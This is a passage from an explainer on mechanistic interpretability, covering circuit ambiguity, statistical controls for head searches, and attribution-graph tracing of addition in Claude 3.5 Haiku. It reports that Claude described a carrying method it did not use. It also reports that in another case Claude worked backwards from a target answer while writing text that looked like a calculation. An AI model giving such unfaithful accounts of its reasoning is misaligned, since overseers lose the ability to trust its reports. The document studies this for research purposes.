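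Of all the possible sub-networks, 85 computed the function perfectly on their own. The researchers then tried to read each neuron in these sub-networks as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per sub-network. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers swapped values in. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

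These totals exaggerate the variety because they count circuits as different even if they differ by only one connection. But two different algorithms both passed the stricter test, which overcounting can't explain. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one. The number of explanations rose steeply as the networks grew, from a median of 38 to 910,000 when working from circuits to readings. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number.

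Better interventions can sometimes decide between the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. If we test circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, A alone and B alone both seem to reproduce the network perfectly. But if we force A to be 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts gets every case right. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

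Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from transformers. Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2, but there is some evidence of instability there. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines methods that find circuits automatically. On the names task in GPT-2 small, a component's importance varied from prompt to prompt even when the researchers calculated it exactly. Averaging over a limited set of prompts and then applying a cut-off can turn small variations into visibly different circuits. The most important connections may still be stable, since the study's measures counted every connection equally.

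### The arithmetic of searching

A student who looks through GPT-2 small's 144 heads for 20 grammatical relations makes 144 × 20 = 2,880 comparisons, even if they calculate no statistics. If no head follows any of these relations and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the student should expect about 29 false alarms (2,880 × 0.01). This average is the same if the heads resemble one another, but the false alarms will then tend to cluster.

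The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.01 / 2,880 ≈ 0.0000035. This works badly with the random-network test because the smallest possible p with B random networks is 1 / (B + 1), so reaching the corrected threshold would take about 288,000 networks.

Two solutions take less computation. The student can retest the 29 discoveries on held-out prompts, which were not used in the search. At the same 1% rate, an average of about 0.3 discoveries should pass by chance. Or the student can repeat the whole search on each random network and compare the trained model's best score with each random network's best score. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

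Neither solution rules out an explanation that is consistent but wrong. A head that only attends to a fixed offset will pass again on new sentences, so the student also needs to compare the explanation with a competing rule, like the one Clark and colleagues used for BERT.

### Testing one claim from start to finish

Suppose a student searches GPT-2 small in this way, using 50 Wikipedia sentences, and finds a head that seems to attend from verbs to their subjects. The results below are invented.

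The student first writes down a claim that could prove false: in this head, the main verb attends more to the subject than to any other word, excluding the first token because it is usually an attention sink. The student also fixes the head, the measure and the number of new sentences at this point.

Next comes a simpler rival. In most short sentences the subject is also the nearest noun before the verb, so a head that looks for the nearest noun would give the same picture. The two explanations differ on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the subject is "keys" and the nearest noun is "cabinet". The student collects 200 ordinary sentences and 200 of this kind:

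| Sentences | Head picks the subject | Nearest-noun rule picks the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The original 50 | 72% | 70% |
| 200 new ones | 64% | 69% |
| 200 with a noun in between | 12% | 0% |

The drop from 72% to 64% is typical for a head chosen for its top score in a search, since part of that score was luck. The last row refutes the claim, because on those sentences the head picked the nearest noun 71% of the time.

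The better hypothesis is now that the head attends to the nearest earlier noun, but the student can't test it on the same sentences they used to form it. They take 200 new sentences from novels, so that the test doesn't rely on Wikipedia's style, and the head picks the nearest earlier noun in 66% of them. A head that always attended two tokens back would pick it in 35%. The student then scores all 144 heads in each of 20 copies of GPT-2 with random weights, and the best of these heads reaches 31%.

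Finally, the student reports the scores of all 144 trained heads, five of which also exceed 50%, and mentions the 2,880 comparisons and the failed first claim. This head is one of several that usually attend from a verb to the nearest earlier noun in two kinds of English text. The student would need patching to test whether GPT-2 uses what the head copies.

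## From small models to current ones: tracing an addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The names circuit explained one task in a model with 144 attention heads. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported an attempt to trace single answers in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* works through several examples, including how the model completes "36+59=" with "95".

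### From heads and layers to features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on the method, explains why the method does not use heads and MLPs as its units. These large components do many unrelated things across the full range of text, so learning that an MLP matters for addition would reveal little about how the model adds. Single neurons are not much better, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

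A single head in this model can also have several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines one that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features. Like a neuron, a feature takes the dot product of the residual stream with an input direction, but it becomes active only above a threshold. It reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

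MLP output at layer l ≈ sum over features in layers up to l of (activation × output direction for layer l)

Training penalises activity as well as error, which keeps most features inactive. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label features mainly by reading texts that activate them.

The imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with features left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of a set of test prompts that excluded very easy ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms at every layer and position to make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match is no evidence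 that the two reach the output in the same way.

### Building the graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features, the token embeddings and the error terms contribute to one another and to the output. With attention and normalisation fixed, each direct effect is a simple product:

link from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The links into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose one earlier feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, another contributes −0.4, and an error term contributes 0.2. The total is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the feature is active if its threshold is 1.

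This extends direct logit attribution, which misses any component that affects the output only through later components. The researchers split the input to every feature along the way, as well as the final logit, so they can trace an effect back through several steps.

The full graph can have millions of links. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. The diagrams in the papers show these groups, and someone else might have grouped the features differently.

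### Two routes to 95

The researchers could check their feature labels unusually well for addition by running all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99 and plotting each feature's activity on a grid of the two numbers. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal line, while one that depends on the last digits appears as evenly spaced points. Without these plots, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", because the texts that activated it fit both labels.

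The graph for 36+59 has two main routes:

| Route | Reads | Combines | Gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Approximate size of each number | "Near 36 plus near 60" | Sum near 92 |
| Last digit | Last digit of each number | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

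Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs the combining features in the middle. A single feature can't detect "the sum is 5" by adding a number for each input and comparing the total with a threshold. If the first input, a, adds f(a) and the second, b, adds g(b), then responding to both 1+4 and 2+3 requires f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) to exceed the threshold. The same four numbers make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of those sums must exceed it too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1+3 or 2+4. The model avoids this by first detecting particular combinations of inputs, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

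To test the graph, the researchers changed features in Claude itself, setting each group to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for either last digit weakened the rest of the last-digit route but left "sum near 92" mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features of either number did the opposite. These results are good evidence that the routes are largely separate.

The exact answers are harder to interpret. Reversing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The test design also somewhat favored the graph, because the researchers chose the range of layers in which each intervention had the largest effect, and their procedure guarantees that changes within that range agree with the graph. They consider the effect on the model's output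 the most important check.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature even when the text doesn't write out the addition.

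### The method Claude described

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but none of the traced routes includes that carrying step. The researchers also made a graph for the longer prompt they used in this conversation and found the same addition features.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no access to its own method. There is good evidence that the model's explanation leaves out the route that estimates the sum's rough size, but weaker evidence that nothing in the model carries a 1, because the graph is incomplete.

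### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, subjectively rather than from a fixed test, that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they believe they found only a small part of the mechanism.

A graph can also describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected copy and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

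Letting features write to many later layers can also hide steps in the model's computation. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, a transcoder confined to single layers showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other step by step. The cross-layer version merged these steps, which makes its graph easier to read but misleading if the model actually goes through them.

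### Explaining where a head attends

Because the graphs use fixed attention patterns, they show what moves between positions but not why a head attended to a particular position. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it, and finding it is the main thing an induction head does. The exercise with a two-layer model explains more about that step than the newer method does.

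Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. An attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) = sum over features a at i and b at j of (a W_Q) · (b W_K)

This omits the constant divisor, bias terms and whatever the features fail to capture. The researchers call it query-key attribution. They illustrate it with a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", in which the model has just read the second "Mary". The numbers here are invented:

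| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Follows Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Nearly all of the 5.3 score comes from two separate matches. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, where the head matches the particular word and, independently, the kind of name. An attention map would show both matches as one bright cell.

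To work out which heads carry each link, they also had to change how they built the graph. Information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of sequences of heads. They therefore used sparse autoencoders to find features in the stream at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one layer of attention. However, this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, and the resulting links may hold only for the prompt being studied.

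For "Aunt Sally", the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on where certain heads attended. The model stopped completing the name with "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to do this for roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

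The method also helped with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph traced the answer "B" only to the earlier letter "B". Query-key attribution showed that some heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, particularly when the model is about to choose an option. Experiments that weakened this feature on B and added it to another option supported the explanation.

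Query-key attribution explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't by itself show why one position received more attention than the others. In many models, the score also depends on position information that isn't in the residual stream. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) take a related approach and look for small sets of directions that make a head attend to a token.

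### Heads across ordinary text

An explanation that fits one prompt may not hold for others. Luger and colleagues studied the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activate it most strongly. The head seems to have the broader function of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They are not certain, partly because they can't yet describe this function precisely enough to test it.

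Another head attends to items that don't belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The two words alone don't explain why, but an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

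Reading heads one by one is impractical for large models, so Katzy and colleagues tried to find recurring patterns automatically. In April 2026, they published work in which they trained their network for filling in attention patterns on 72 million examples from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They then used it to group each head's patterns by similarity. Random tokens produced few recognisable structures, and some square patterns that appeared on Java code were absent. The comparison with random tokens is a useful control, but it does not show what the squares do.

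The groups also predicted whether the model would complete a piece of code correctly. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, depending on the task. Half the completions in the data were correct, so the lowest result is only a little better than guessing.

Removing heads that mattered to this prediction sometimes improved accuracy. The largest model gained 271 correct answers over 2,000 cases of predicting the end of a line. But the researchers had chosen 1,000 cases it originally got right and 1,000 it got wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller on code where the model is usually right. Removing hundreds of heads made every correct answer wrong. Katzy and colleagues present their method as a way to find heads worth studying, not to explain them.

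### When the architecture changes

Some recent open-weight models lack parts that a beginner's notebook expects. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use a form of linear attention in three of every four layers, and so does Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. In its simplest form, linear attention replaces the stored keys and values with one running matrix:

S(i) = S(i − 1) + key(i)ᵀ value(i)

output(i) = query(i) S(i)

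Expanding the second line gives a sum of earlier values, each multiplied by query(i) · key(j). These products can be put in a table, but they are not shares of attention because they can be negative or greater than 1, such as 2, −1 and 0.5 for three positions. The versions in these models also let old entries fade and partly overwrite them, so later tokens affect how much of an earlier token's entry remains. An attention viewer can still show the remaining quarter of the layers, but a reader may miss information that moved through the others.

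The change is not universal. MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model, then returned to softmax attention throughout in M2.

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams, writes its result back to them in different amounts, and mixes them with one another. DeepSeek-V4 uses a version that constrains the mixing to keep training stable.

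To use direct logit attribution, a researcher then has to follow a head's contribution through every later mixture, holding the mixing weights fixed if they depend on the input. Suppose a head adds (0, 2) to stream A, and the next layer's mixing keeps 80% of A in place and moves 20% to stream B. If the model reads its answer from A alone, only (0, 1.6) of the head's output counts. In the direction for "Mary" minus "John", (−1, 2), the head contributes 3.2 instead of 4.

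The introductory methods are affected to different degrees:

| Method | Linear attention layers | Several residual streams |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Not available in the usual form | Still available |
| Direct logit attribution | Works as before | Must follow the mixing |
| Logit lens | Works as before | Must combine the streams first |
| Ablation and patching | Work, including on the running matrix | Work, but one stream may not be enough |

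### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token takes a separate run through the layers, called a forward pass. If Claude had written "carry the 1" before giving its answer to 36+59, later passes could have used those words. The graph for "95" would then show only the last step of a longer computation.

Making a graph for every token is impractical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

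The written reasoning can't simply replace the internal analysis either. In another of the paper's examples, Claude already had a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it, but the text it wrote looked like a calculation.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyzed attention between sentences. They averaged the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences, which made the table of weights small enough to read. They then looked for heads in which later sentences concentrate their attention on a few earlier ones, and called these receiver heads. The sentences that receive this attention tend to be those in which the model plans or reconsiders its approach, more than those in which it calculates.

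Like other attention maps, the averaged table doesn't show whether later text depends on the sentences it attends to. To test this, the researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the token probabilities in later sentences changed. However, blocking attention can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the sentence's content.
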